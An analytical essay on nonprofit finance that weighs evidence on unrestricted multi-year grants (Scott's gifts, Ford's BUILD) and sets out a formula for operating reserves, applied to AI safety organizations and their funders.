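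A nonprofit whose real overhead is 25 percent of its total costs loses money on a project grant that caps overhead at 15 percent of the grant. A $1 million grant pays for $850,000 of direct work and $150,000 of overhead, but that much direct work needs about $283,000 of overhead, so the nonprofit has to find another $133,000 elsewhere. A second grant like this doubles the shortfall, so an organization can get poorer even as it grows quickly on project grants.

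The other drawback is that the grantee can't move money without permission when its plans change. Yet 73 percent of the foundation chief executives told Buteau and colleagues that they offer "flexible" project grants. When asked what was flexible about them, 35 percent described money that the grantee could spend freely within the project. Others meant that the grantee could ask to change the terms, which a grantee can do under any restricted grant.

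### The claim, and how often funders act on it

Groups such as the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project and Grantmakers for Effective Organizations argue that multi-year general support makes grantees more stable, lets them take risks and gives them time to improve their programs. Many supporters also believe in a "nonprofit starvation cycle", in which donors dislike overhead and earmark their gifts for projects, so nonprofits spend too little on management, systems and savings. The nonprofits then achieve less than they could, so donors give less, and the nonprofits have even less to spend on management the next year.

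The argument for trust-based philanthropy combines two separable features of a grant, flexibility and duration. A one-year unrestricted grant lets a director reallocate money but not promise anyone a job for two years, while a three-year project grant does the reverse. The ideal grant in this literature is both unrestricted and multi-year, and it is usually also large, so it is hard to tell which feature is responsible for any benefit.

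Few grants have been both multiyear and general support. In the Center's data for the ten years before the pandemic, 57 percent of grants ran for at least two years and 21 percent were general support, but only 12.4 percent were both. If funders had decided on length and restrictions independently, about 12 percent would have been both (0.57 × 0.21), so general support grants were hardly more likely than project grants to run for at least two years. Foundations were much more willing to commit for multiple years than to let grantees decide how to spend the money.

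Nonprofit leaders described the benefits much as the theory predicts. Sixty-six percent mentioned the ability to plan for the future, 30 percent the chance to focus on their work, and 26 percent the ability to invest in staff. Only 41 percent had received a multi-year general grant in the previous year, and for most of them such grants made up less than a quarter of their foundation funding.

Such answers are much more reliable about planning than about impact. A director knows whether she can plan two years ahead, so she is probably right when she says a grant let her do so. But when she says her organization now does more good, she may be swayed by her wish to believe it and to win more such grants. The sample is also limited, since only 35 percent of the nonprofit leaders and 28 percent of the foundation chiefs replied.

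Although 63 percent of foundation chief executives favored giving multi-year general support to more of their grantees, only 17 percent of those already giving some expected to give more in the next year. Buteau and colleagues found no common barrier that explained this gap. Of 109 chief executives who gave this support or were about to start, 21 had run into obstacles. Few respondents blamed their boards, despite boards' reputation for blocking such grants. Ten leaders of community foundations said they had too little money of their own to commit. Most chief executives who gave no multi-year general support said it didn't fit their foundation's approach.

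The Center concluded that foundations hadn't made multi-year general support a priority. But the barrier may be that "it doesn't fit our approach". One chief executive said that the foundation's resources were for "conducting the work", and a funder that wants particular work done has a good reason to restrict its grants. It is also easy to favor general support in a survey. The Center's interviews with leaders of 24 foundations don't help answer this question, because it chose foundations that gave more multi-year general support than usual or had greatly increased it.

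### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The largest test of unrestricted giving so far is that of the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 nonprofits in five years. Her staff researched organizations quietly and then called to offer them money, often when they had never applied. Recipients could spend it on anything, at any time, with little or no reporting. The median gift among survey respondents was $5 million, or 77 percent of the recipient's annual budget.

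The Center published *Breaking the Mold*, the last of three reports on these gifts, in 2025. Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues surveyed 813 leaders of recipient nonprofits and 243 foundation leaders. They also compared the tax filings of over 1,000 recipients with those of nonprofits that had similar budgets, fields and sources of income but no gift from Scott.

The median recipient's expenses rose by nearly 50 percent in the two years after the gift, compared with about 25 percent in the comparison group. By then, recipients also had about twice as many months of liquid unrestricted net assets. Nearly 90 percent of the leaders said the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their organization's long-term finances, and 70 percent said it had significantly strengthened the organization's ability to carry out its mission.

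In the survey, 62 percent of foundation leaders named a funding cliff, a sudden drop when the money runs out, as a main drawback of Scott's approach. Only 7 percent of recipients expected a lot of difficulty in covering the continuing costs of what the gift had paid for, and another 21 percent expected some. Nonprofit Quarterly said the study found that recipients were in better shape "after funds were spent". But only 15 percent of recipients had spent all the money, and even those who got their gifts in 2020 had spent just 60 percent at the median, so funders and recipients were both guessing about the cliff.

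A study by Walsh, an economist at Harvard, allows a better guess. Walsh matched each of 567 recipients with four similar nonprofits and used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the recipients after the gift and subtracts the change in the matched group over the same period. This works if the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the gift, as they did before it.

By Walsh's estimate, recipients increased their spending over the gift year and the next two by a total of 106 percent of the average gift. That seems to contradict the survey, in which most of the money was unspent. However, recipients also attracted new donations and government grants worth 64 percent of the average gift, so only about 42 percent had to come out of the gift itself. These are the amounts for every $100 of the average gift, with the last three years projected on the assumption that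 spending and donations stay at the level of the second year:

| Years after the gift | Extra spending ($) | Extra donations ($) | Taken from the gift ($) | Left of the gift ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 13 | 8 | 92 |
| 1 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 82 |
| 2 | 50 | 26 | 24 | 58 |
| 3 (projected) | 50 | 26 | 24 | 34 |
| 4 (projected) | 50 | 26 | 24 | 10 |
| 5 (projected) | 50 | 26 | 24 | −14 |

On these assumptions the money runs out in the fifth year, which is also Walsh's estimate. The average gift in the sample was $8.4 million, so the average recipient would then have to raise another $2 million a year or cut its spending by that much. For gifts made in 2020, the fifth year was 2025, but the Center's survey closed in July 2024 and its tax data stop at 2023, so neither could have shown a shortfall that year. Some recipients will avoid one. Of the leaders surveyed, 36 percent planned to spread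 the money over six years or more, and 23 percent had put or would put some of it into an endowment.

The two studies reached different results on reserves. Walsh found no significant change in recipients' savings relative to their spending, whereas the Center found that recipients had twice the reserves of the comparison group. Part of that gap may have existed before the gift, because Scott's team looked for organizations with stable finances and the Center didn't match the two groups on reserves. But Walsh's measure seems too crude to settle the matter. It divides each year's spending by the assets at the end of the previous year, so the gift doesn't count as savings in the year it arrives. The estimate for liquid savings was also very imprecise. An organization that receives a gift worth most of a year's budget and still holds over half of the gift two years later has almost certainly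 increased its reserves, at least for a while.

Walsh's result on overhead is more of a problem for the trust-based case. The share these nonprofits spent on overhead barely changed after they received a big unrestricted gift, even at those that had previously depended heavily on restricted money. If restrictions had left them short of money for management and systems, that share should have risen. The simplest explanation is that they already had about as much overhead as they wanted, perhaps because they could move enough unrestricted money around to get it. But Scott had picked organizations with good records and sound finances, which are the least likely to be short of money for overhead. Walsh also warns that some recipients may have raised their overhead share while others cut it, leaving the average about the same.

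Neither study isolates the effect of general support, because the comparison nonprofits got nothing from Scott. A nonprofit that unexpectedly receives 77 percent of its annual budget will grow under almost any terms. To measure what the lack of restrictions added, a researcher would have to compare Scott's recipients with similar nonprofits that got equally large project grants, and there is no such group.

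The Center also has a stake in the debate. It received $10 million from Scott, although it left itself out of the survey and paid for the study with other donors' money. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Things We Just Learned About MacKenzie Scott's Giving*, a co-author said that "the data shows this type of grant making works" and that nonprofits needed more of it soon. This doesn't make the tax figures wrong, but it is a reason to rely on them more than on the Center's interpretation of them.

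### Ford's five-year grants

Scott's gifts arrived all at once, with no promise of more. The Ford Foundation's BUILD program is closer to what trust-based philanthropy normally recommends. Devex's *What Ford's $2B trust-based initiative can teach fundraisers today* reports that Ford had reviewed its own grantmaking and found mostly two-year project grants, even to long-term partners. In 2016 it began giving up to 300 social justice organizations five years of flexible support. Part of each grant was for strengthening the organization itself, in whatever way the grantee chose.

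The consultancy NIRAS evaluated the program twice. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022) reported that 83 percent of surveyed grantees felt more financially resilient than before. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 110 survey responses and 27 interviews. It reported that 85 percent felt more resilient and 83 percent said BUILD had contributed to their impact to a large extent.

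Some of the stories behind these figures are convincing. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a US civil rights organization, had used its grant to build a rainy-day fund. When donations dried up early in the pandemic, it kept its staffing steady until donations resumed in the summer of 2020, while other organizations made cuts.

The financial data are much thinner, because Dwyer-Voss and colleagues could get enough accounts from only 22 grantees. These grantees' reserves, measured as months of liquid unrestricted net assets, rose by 4 months on average but by only 0.9 months at the median, so a few organizations must have gained a great deal and many gained little. There was no control group, so the interviewers asked grantees to imagine how they would have fared on restricted grants that they had to renew every year. The answers show only what grantees believe such grants would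 have done.

The evaluators also found that grantees with a second BUILD grant were the most likely to credit the program with a large contribution to their impact (91 percent, compared with 77 percent of those still waiting to hear about further funding). They acknowledge that Ford's staff may simply have renewed the grantees that were doing best. The groups were also small, with 32 grantees in one and 26 in the other. Still, the comparison weakens the suspicion that grantees praise a funder to get more money, because those still waiting had the most to gain from flattery and were the least enthusiastic.

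Ford had an interest in the result, having written during the first evaluation that it hoped the work would help shift philanthropy toward more flexible support. NIRAS's *A participatory, iterative and adaptive developmental evaluation of the Ford Foundation's BUILD* (2020) puts the value of the first contract at about $3.6 million, and NIRAS (2023) gives €2 million for the second. Ford also paid for the Center's 2020 survey and was among the donors behind the Scott study, so much of the favorable evidence on general support has the same sponsor. The unfavorable findings in the BUILD reports deserve particular attention because neither Ford nor its evaluators had any motive to exaggerate them.

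Most of the problems with Ford's BUILD grants concern the end of the grant. In 2024, 38 percent of grantees said that uncertainty about future BUILD money had disrupted their planning, up from 25 percent in 2021. Ford's staff aimed to discuss the transition at least a year before a grant ended. But in early 2024, 56 percent of the grantees that had started in 2019 had heard nothing, even though their grants were due to end that year. Bisiaux and colleagues found that some grantees had begun cutting back in year three because they expected the money to stop. Others assumed their grants would be renewed and ran their organizations accordingly. By 2024, 30 percent of grantees said that the growth BUILD had paid for wasn't sustainable.

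A director with a five-year grant can plan five years ahead only at the start. With a year left and no word on renewal, she is in the same position as someone with a one-year grant, except that she probably has more staff. One former director, whose organization got about 20 percent of its budget from BUILD, described not knowing whether to hire. A manager at another organization, where BUILD's share was 10 to 15 percent, said it had helped to know early on that there would be no second grant. Early notice costs the funder nothing and may help planning as much as another year of funding.

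Ford has since decided to end BUILD but has promised to spread flexible support across most of its grantmaking, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn't*.

### What the critics get right

About a fifth of the foundation leaders in the Scott study thought that a nonprofit that receives unrestricted money and owes no report would be less accountable for spending it well, while about 60 percent thought it would make no difference. The best evidence for the critics is Walsh's finding on pay. Two years after a gift from Scott, the highest-paid employee earned 9 percent more than at similar nonprofits, the next four 13.6 percent more, and everyone else 5.8 percent more. Walsh takes this as a possible sign that managers used their new freedom partly for their own benefit.

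The loss would be small. In the second year, the extra pay for the top five came to 1.7 cents per dollar of the average gift. Walsh reaches the headline figure of 23 cents per dollar of new money by assuming that the raises last forever. Better pay may also have kept good people from leaving, which Walsh didn't test. A funder can give general support and still hold the organization accountable by asking each year what it achieved and declining to renew if the results are poor. A project report mostly proves that the grantee spent the money on the project, not that the project was worth doing.

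The complaint about unclear results is harder to answer. Thirty-six percent of foundation leaders said they didn't know how effective Scott's approach was at increasing nonprofits' impact. One remarked that there wasn't much to learn from it without evidence. Thirty-two percent of recipients were collecting no information on how the gift affected the people they served. The most common method among the rest was to count those people, and only 2 percent were running a randomized trial.

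Defenders reply that a funder can judge an organization as well as a project. Foundation chiefs have come to agree. In 2006 they most often told the Center that project grants were better for assessing a grantee's results, but by 2020 they no longer did. Funders also can't fully credit a project grant with the results if the grantee would have done the project anyway. The critics are right about the research, however. The Scott and BUILD studies measured budgets, reserves, pay and opinions. Nobody compared the work of nonprofits on general support with that of similar nonprofits on project grants, so the last step in the causal claim, from better planning to better results, is supported only by common sense and what grantees say. Common sense is some evidence, but it would also lead one to expect that restrictions were leaving nonprofits short of money for overhead, and Walsh found no sign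 of that among Scott's recipients.

Critics of trust-based philanthropy suspect that it favors people the funder already knows. When Buteau and colleagues asked program officers how they chose grantees for multi-year general support, the most common answer, from 31 percent, was the foundation's relationship with the grantee. Only 21 percent mentioned what the grantee needed or asked for, and 28 percent had received any training in deciding who should get general support. The Center points out that relying on relationships can put organizations led by people of color at a disadvantage, since those leaders report slightly weaker relationships with funders.

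Scott's method shows that a funder can give unrestricted money to strangers if it does enough research first. But those strangers can't tell why it chose them or passed over others, and 46 percent of foundation leaders counted this lack of transparency as a main drawback. Program officers' friendships presumably influence project grants too, but a project proposal at least gives the funder something specific to judge an unknown applicant on, while a request for general support depends mostly on trust. An applicant without connections may do better to start with a small project grant, as long as the funder is willing to switch to general support after seeing some work.

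Critics also worry that general support removes the pressure to stop failing work. When a project grant ends, somebody outside the organization must decide whether the project deserves more money. With five years of general support, a director can keep a weak program going because its staff are her friends or because she started it.

A project grant can protect failing work just as well, though. If the money can be spent only on that project, a director who loses faith in it has to either carry on or hand the money back, and most will carry on. With general support, she can close the project and move its staff to something better. The choice between the two depends on who will notice the failure first and act on it. In research, that is usually the people doing the work, so general support is better for an honest and self-critical team, while an outside deadline is better for a team that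 can't admit mistakes. A funder that isn't sure which kind of team it has could give general support for a shorter period, because the renewal date creates outside pressure without restricting how the money is spent.

Even supporters of unrestricted funding accept some restricted grants, but they object to funders restricting grants out of habit. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that at an event on the Scott study, the Center's president said restricted grants often make sense, and another panelist gave separate projects and joint ventures between organizations as examples.

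### General support in AI safety

Established AI safety organizations receive substantial general support. It makes up about 87 percent of the combined value of Coefficient Giving's 2026 general, data center and computing grants to Epoch AI, and Redwood Research has also received a large general grant. Calls for proposals, such as the one from Schmidt Sciences, tend to lead to project funding. Apart Research's shortage of core funding was another example of the overhead problem.

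Funders seldom publish their reasons for restricting a grant. Judging from the pattern of grants, the most important is probably how much of the organization the funder wants to support. One program officer told Buteau and colleagues that general support was suitable when the funder would approve of anything the grantee might spend it on. An organization that works only on AI safety comes close to meeting this test. A university could spend general support on a chemistry building, so a funder that wants safety research from a professor has to restrict the grant.

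The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale when a funder likes only one of a nonprofit's several programs. Some costs, such as computing or an office lease, are also large and easy to price separately. A safety funder may also worry about research that makes AI systems more capable without making them safer, because under a general grant the grantee decides which research fits that description.

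For groups that work on policy, general support has a legal advantage. US law bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, but grantees may use general support for lobbying as far as the law permits, as Dwyer-Voss and colleagues explain in a note on Ford's grants. A group funded entirely by foundation project grants may be unable to pay for lobbying, even on a bill it has studied for years.

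The research on Scott's gifts fits some of these organizations better than others. The median recipient in the survey had 50 staff and a budget of $7 million, and Scott's team had checked each recipient's record. Redwood, Epoch and FAR.AI are comparable at least in funding, but a new group of three people isn't. The Center found that recipients with budgets below $2.8 million had no more trouble with the gift than larger ones, but they had passed the same checks. So the evidence favors general support for organizations that a funder has already examined closely, but offers little guidance on the rest.

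AI safety also has fewer funders than other nonprofit fields. The organizations in the Scott and BUILD studies usually received unrestricted money on top of income from many other sources. Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient, so even with general support, its director will have to ask Coefficient for the next grant and has good reason to avoid projects that Coefficient would dislike, even if nobody there ever objects to one. A modest project grant from a second funder might give such an organization more independence than a larger general grant from the first.

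## How large a reserve a nonprofit needs

An operating reserve must be unrestricted money, so an organization funded by project grants can hardly build one. The usual advice is to keep enough for three to six months of spending. That is sensible for a charity with many donors but probably too low for a research group with one main funder, because it doesn't account for how much income an organization could lose at once or how long it would take to replace.

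### Precautionary saving

A company can pay its shareholders less in a bad year, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, so when its income falls it must cut its work or draw on savings. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, give the example of a soup kitchen in upper Manhattan after the stock market decline of 2000 and 2001, when more people needed meals and donors had less to give. Without savings, the kitchen might have had to cut back. Economists call money held against such shocks precautionary saving.

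A large reserve can also tempt managers to spend money on pet projects or higher salaries, whereas they have little to misuse if the charity needs all of this year's income to run its programs. Fisman and Hubbard cite the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii with $10 billion in 1997, whose trustees invested its money in companies they owned. Donors can guard against such misuse by insisting that charities spend gifts at once, or by monitoring what happens to the savings. They could also keep the money and promise to cover any shortfall. Fisman and Hubbard suggest donors might not want to do this, because managers often know better than donors what their organization needs and would find it burdensome to ask for money after every surprise.

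The right amount of saving depends on how uncertain income is. Ogura and Yi (2015), in *Determinants of saving in U.S. nonprofit organizations*, work this out for an imaginary nonprofit that exists for two periods. If it cares equally about both and knows that its income will fall by a certain amount, it saves half that amount now, so that it can spend the same in each period. If it expects no fall but can't be sure, it still saves something:

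*precautionary saving = ¼ × prudence × variance of income*

Prudence is a number that is larger when deep cuts do disproportionate harm. Variance is the square of the typical swing in income, so an organization whose income swings twice as widely should save four times as much. The formula is an approximation for fairly small swings, so it doesn't suit a group that could lose 60 percent of its income overnight. It still shows why the same number of months of reserves can't be right for every organization.

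Nonprofits with unsteady income seem to save more. Fisman and Hubbard compared savings (net assets divided by annual expenses) across 23 fields, using the tax filings of 4,546 organizations from 1987 to 1996. Income volatility accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in savings between fields. The median arts organization had fairly volatile income and net assets worth 3.6 years of expenses, while the median health organization had steadier income and only 0.6 years. But the median educational organization had 2.4 years, even though its income was about as steady as a health organization's, so other factors matter too. All these figures overstate what an organization could spend in an emergency, because net assets include buildings and permanent endowments.

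Ogura and Yi found the same link between volatile revenue and savings among 8,933 nonprofits in 2000–2004. They also found that organizations that relied more on public support, such as donations, had larger savings. But *Financial factors that influence the size of nonprofit operating reserves*, based on 460,437 observations from 1998 to 2003, reports smaller reserves where donations were larger. The results may conflict because the studies measure savings differently. A museum's endowment, for example, is part of its net assets but not of its operating reserve. Ogura and Yi warn against treating their own result as causal, because donors may give less to organizations that have saved.

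None of this shows whether donors' fear of misuse keeps savings down. Fisman and Hubbard looked for signs of that effect by comparing charities' savings in states whose attorneys general have many powers over charities with savings in states where they have few. They found no clear difference.

### Testing the three-to-six-month rule

According to the Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience*, a US working group called the Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative suggests a minimum reserve of three months' expenses at the lowest point of the year. People often leave out the condition about the lowest point. A group that receives a grant each January and spends all of it by December has twelve months of cash when the grant arrives, but it has no reserve, because its reserve is what remains on the day before the next grant.

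Donations can be just as uneven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, received 71 percent of the donations to its 2025 fundraiser, excluding matching funds, in the last week of the year, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

In *Surviving the Black Swan Event*, Irvin and Furneaux (2021) measured revenue volatility in 25 nonprofit subsectors, calculated a reserve target for each, and compared the targets with the three-month rule. The targets differ sharply, and the highest is a full year of total expenses, because organizations with more volatile revenue have to be ready for deeper shortfalls. Irvin and Furneaux conclude that three months may be a severe underestimate for some organizations, and that nonprofits and funders should pay attention to the size of reserves as well as the mix of income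 sources. But organizations within a subsector also differ, and a research institute with thirty funders shouldn't have the same target as one with a single funder.

Calabrese (2018), in *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?*, tested whether reserves help when money is short. The study used US tax filings from 1995 to 2011 and compared each nonprofit with itself over time, so lasting differences between organizations, such as a hospital and a theater, don't distort the result. When a nonprofit's spending fell below its usual trend, reserves narrowed the gap slightly. Calabrese concluded that six months of reserves, the top of the usual range, is too little to hold all spending at its trend. It may cover part of the gap while managers look for other solutions.

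The effect could be small because the reserves were small or because managers were reluctant to use them. Calabrese's results suggest that managers put current spending ahead of saving, which would leave them with too little in a downturn. The effect could also be small because the data counted some savings as reserves when they weren't available to spend. *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes* points out that nonprofits have many kinds of savings and that tax filings make it hard to tell how much is operating reserve.

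Calabrese found no significant evidence that managers' pay rises with reserves, or that nonprofits use reserves to protect overhead more than programs. This is reassuring, although a manager's pet project wouldn't show up in these results because it would usually count as program spending. Walsh found that pay rose after MacKenzie Scott's gifts, but a sudden gift worth most of a year's budget is a bigger temptation than a reserve built over years.

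For a nonprofit that could lose its main funder, companies that suddenly lost much of their revenue may be a better comparison than nonprofits in an ordinary downturn. *The Black Swan problem* examines 65 years of company accounts for unexpected one-year falls in revenue of 30 to 90 percent. Cash protected jobs after such a fall, but a strong balance sheet and flexible operations did not reliably do so.

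*One year in* (Parr, 2026) reports a survey of 488 leaders and employees of Massachusetts nonprofits. Staffing had fallen since January 2025 at 36 percent of the organizations that could run for less than six months without revenue, and at 21 percent of those that could run for longer. Low reserves may not have caused the drop in staffing, because losing a large grant is likely to leave an organization with both fewer staff and less money.

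### A formula for grant-funded groups

A grant-funded organization usually knows which grants it could lose, so it can size its reserve from those instead of from an average:

*reserve = monthly burn × share of income at risk × months needed to replace it + wind-down costs*

Suppose an organization spends $200,000 a month and its income just covers this. One funder supplies 60 percent of the income and would take nine months to replace. If that funder left, the organization would be short $120,000 a month for nine months, a total of $1.08 million, or 5.4 months of spending. The reserve can be smaller than nine months of spending because the other 40 percent of the income would keep arriving.

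The next table gives the reserve in months of total spending, before wind-down costs:

| Share of income at risk | 3 months to replace | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 10.8 |

A reserve of three months' expenses is more than enough for a charity whose largest donor gives 10 percent of its income. A group that gets 90 percent of its income from one funder needs a larger reserve unless it can replace that funder in a little over three months.

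Wind-down costs are the expenses of closing in an orderly way if the search for a new funder fails. They were $300,000 in the earlier worked example, and adding the same amount here raises the reserve to $1.38 million, or 6.9 months. An organization that saved only the $1.08 million could still close properly, but it would have to stop searching sooner. At $120,000 a month, it would be down to $300,000 after six and a half months and would have to start closing then, two and a half months before it expected new money.

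The number of months is the hardest part to estimate. Coefficient Giving's grants take two to seven months to arrange, and a director needs time before that to find an interested funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's annual round can take far longer. A group that lost its main funder just before the April deadline could have money by the end of the year. If the loss came just after the deadline, the group would have to wait for the next round, and the money would arrive 17 to 20 months after the loss. One of the fund's faster speculation grants might fill some of the gap, but it isn't guaranteed. Nine months is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for a group with good prospects, and an optimistic one for a group that few other funders want to support.

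The share at risk should include every funder that might leave for the same reason. If one foundation gives 40 percent of the budget and also finances a small fund that gives another 20 percent, the organization should plan on losing 60 percent.

A nonprofit can hold a smaller reserve if its funder promises notice or if it plans to cut spending. If the funder in the example promises six months' notice before it stops paying, only three of the nine months are uncovered, and the reserve falls by $720,000, from $1.08 million to $360,000. If the organization instead cuts its costs by a fifth after three months, its monthly shortfall falls from $120,000 to $80,000, and it needs $840,000 over the nine months, ignoring severance pay. Calabrese thought six months of reserves might be enough for this kind of partial use.

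The formula gives the cost of losing a funder but doesn't account for how likely that is. An organization with an 80 percent chance of renewal each year will probably be refused at least once in five renewals, so it should expect to need the reserve. If the chance of renewal is 95 percent, the risk of a refusal over five renewals is only 23 percent, and the organization might reasonably save less. Holding money in reserve also delays the work it could fund, which matters more to people who think the work is urgent.

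An organization that takes in $2.4 million a year and saves 5 percent of it would need nine years to build a reserve of $1.08 million. A young research group therefore has to ask for the money directly, either as part of a general support grant or in a public appeal.

### What nonprofits have saved

Most US nonprofits have less in reserve than the formula would require of a group with one main funder. The 2025 survey of 2,206 organizations by Miller and colleagues found that 52 percent had three months of cash or less, including 18 percent with one month or less, and only 20 percent had more than six months. The share with three months or less had been 53 percent in 2014, then dropped to 39 percent in 2021, after a period of larger and more flexible funding during the pandemic, before rising again.

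These figures may make nonprofits look poorer than they are. Miller and colleagues also report that 66 percent of respondents had reserve funds separate from their operating cash, although only 47 percent of those with budgets under $250,000 did. But Calabrese found in *Running on Empty* that size did little to predict how much a nonprofit had saved, and called the lack of reserves a problem for the whole sector.

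The 2026 figures vary widely. In the Massachusetts survey, MassINC Polling Group (2026) asked organizations how long they could keep operating if revenue stopped. Seventeen percent estimated less than three months, 20 percent three to six months and 46 percent six months or more, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. *Nonprofit Finance Teams Seem To Be Staying In Place*, in The NonProfit Times, reports a financial services company's survey in which 85 percent of nonprofits could last six months or less on unrestricted reserves. Different questions probably explain much of the gap. Respondents asked how long they could "maintain operations" may include every account and assume some cuts, while those asked about unrestricted reserves should count only those reserves.

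Reserves are probably under pressure this year. *State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026) surveyed 380 US nonprofits in February. Thirty-nine percent had run a deficit in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 22 percent in 2022, and 44 percent were considering drawing on their reserves. Some of those deficits may only reflect the accounting for multi-year grants. But foundations had cut funding to 44 percent of the nonprofits since January 2025, and lower foundation income was among the most common explanations for a deficit.

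### Targets in AI safety

Few AI safety groups publish a reserve target, and the published ones are well above six months. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, aims for 12 months. It sought $400,000 to expand in 2026 while keeping to that target. The formula gives 12 months, excluding wind-down costs, for an organization that could lose all its income and would need a year to replace it.

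A reserve target set in months of spending makes growth more expensive. If the Center hires a researcher who costs $150,000 a year, it needs $150,000 for the first year's costs and another $150,000 to keep its reserve at 12 months. The addition to the reserve is a one-time expense, but the Center needs both sums at the same time.

MIRI aims for at least two years of reserves, partly so that it can start long projects. Fisman and Hubbard, however, cite a guideline from the National Center for Nonprofit Boards that a nonprofit should hold no more than two years' expenses.

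| Guideline or target | Months of spending |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative | At least 3, at the year's lowest point |
| Rule of thumb tested by Calabrese | Up to 6 |
| Irvin and Furneaux | Up to 12, depending on the subsector |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 12 |
| MIRI | At least 24 |
| National Center for Nonprofit Boards | No more than 24 |

A nonprofit's savings can fall well short of such targets, especially if it is growing. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI and informs members of Congress, had about $1.8 million in charitable funds when it appealed for more money on Manifund. It had spent $1.12 million of such funds in 2025, and at that rate the money would have lasted about 19 months. But its base budget for 2026 was $3.87 million, which would use up the money in less than six months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supplied at least $1.6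 million of the roughly $2.3 million the institute received over the previous year, or about 70 percent. If replacing that funder took nine months, the reserve under the formula would be 6.3 months of spending at the new rate. The institute also needs the $1.8 million for this year's work, so very little of it is a reserve.

### Why having few funders calls for more

Dependence on a few funders increases two of the formula's terms. A larger share of income is at risk, and replacing it takes longer because there are fewer places to apply. During its 2025 appeal, Apart Research wrote that other AI safety organizations depended on a few funders about as heavily as it did.

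The remaining funders may also be short of money at the same time. In 2023, donations to the Long-Term Future Fund were low compared with the number and quality of its applications. EA Funds (2023) attributed much of this to the collapse of FTX, which had also left other organizations with larger funding gaps, and part of it to falling prices of technology stocks and cryptocurrencies. As with the soup kitchen, the same shock reduced the supply of money and increased the number of people asking for it. A director who estimates that fundraising will take nine months, based on a normal year, will be too optimistic about a year like that.

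Doing good work may not fully protect a grantee from losing funding either. Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, says that many of its past institutional funders have stopped or greatly reduced their support because of political or institutional constraints, not because they doubt its cost-effectiveness. The funders may have other reasons that they haven't shared.

A nonprofit with more funders can hold a smaller reserve. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents the group's several funders as a way to get through changes in the funding environment. Suppose replacing any funder takes nine months. An organization with a single funder needs nine months of reserves, while one with three equal funders needs three months to survive the loss of any one of them. If each of the three has an independent 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, there is about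 a 10 percent chance that two or more leave, and surviving the loss of two would require six months of reserves. Having several funders still greatly reduces the reserve needed, though by less if they tend to leave together.

However, the field's largest funder has been growing and has a good record of paying what it approves. Its grantees may face a smaller chance of sudden loss than a charity with several struggling donors. It would also be wasteful for each grantee to save separately against losing the same funder. Twenty grantees that each held the $1.08 million reserve from the example would have $21.6 million set aside. If each had a 10 percent chance of losing the funder in a given year, an average of only two would need their reserves each year. If the losses were independent, a common fund of $5.4 million would cover everyone in about 99 percent of years, provided somebody refilled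 it each year.

The funder could provide the same protection by promising every grantee long notice or an exit grant. This would work well when the funder drops a few grantees on their merits. It would be much more expensive if the funder abandoned a whole line of work, because many grantees would need the money at once. The promise would be worthless if the funder collapsed, as FTX did, so grantees need their own savings for that case.

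## How funders treat grantees that hold reserves

A grantee can build a reserve only if its funders let it keep what it saves. A funder with limited money has good reason to look at an applicant's bank balance, since a group about to miss payroll needs help more than one with enough money to cover a year of costs. But if grantees expect their next grant to shrink by every dollar they save, they have little reason to save.

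### Topping up to twelve months

Suppose a funder gives each grantee just enough to start the year with 12 months of runway:

*grant = 12 × monthly burn − cash in hand*

Two organizations do equally good work and depend entirely on this funder. Each starts the year with $2.4 million of unrestricted money and a budget of $200,000 a month. The first spends its whole budget. The second puts off two hires, moves to a cheaper office and saves $600,000, or three months' costs. Both plan to spend $200,000 a month in the following year.

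| $ million | First organization | Second organization |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start of year 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Spending in year 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Cash left | 0 | 0.6 |
| Next grant | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Cash at the start of year 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The second organization's grant is smaller by three months of expenses, so it starts year 2 with the same runway as the first. The funder can give the $600,000 to someone else, but the organization that went without the hires gains nothing from it.

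If the funder had refused to renew, the second organization would have been better off, because it would have had three months to find another funder while the first would have had no money. Saving therefore still works as insurance, but it is very expensive. To have three months of reserves at the end of year 2, the second organization must cut its spending by $600,000 again, and it must do the same every year after that. Over five years, it gives up $3 million of work to maintain a $600,000 reserve, whereas it would give up $600,000 once if the funder ignored its savings.

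Saving can even leave an organization worse off. If the funder estimates next year's costs from last year's spending, the second organization seems to need only $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million for the year. The funder deducts the $600,000 in the bank and gives $1.2 million. Saving $600,000 has therefore reduced the organization's grant by $1.2 million. To avoid this, the organization should make sure the funder works from next year's budget.

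The same deduction applies to money from other donors. If the first organization had raised $600,000 elsewhere, its grant would also have fallen by $600,000. A funder that tops up its grantees gives them little reason to look for other funders, even though having several would reduce the reserve they need.

Few funders are likely to follow the formula this strictly. One that covers half of each grantee's shortfall would deduct only half of any savings:

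*savings kept after renewal = amount saved × (1 − share deducted from later grants)*

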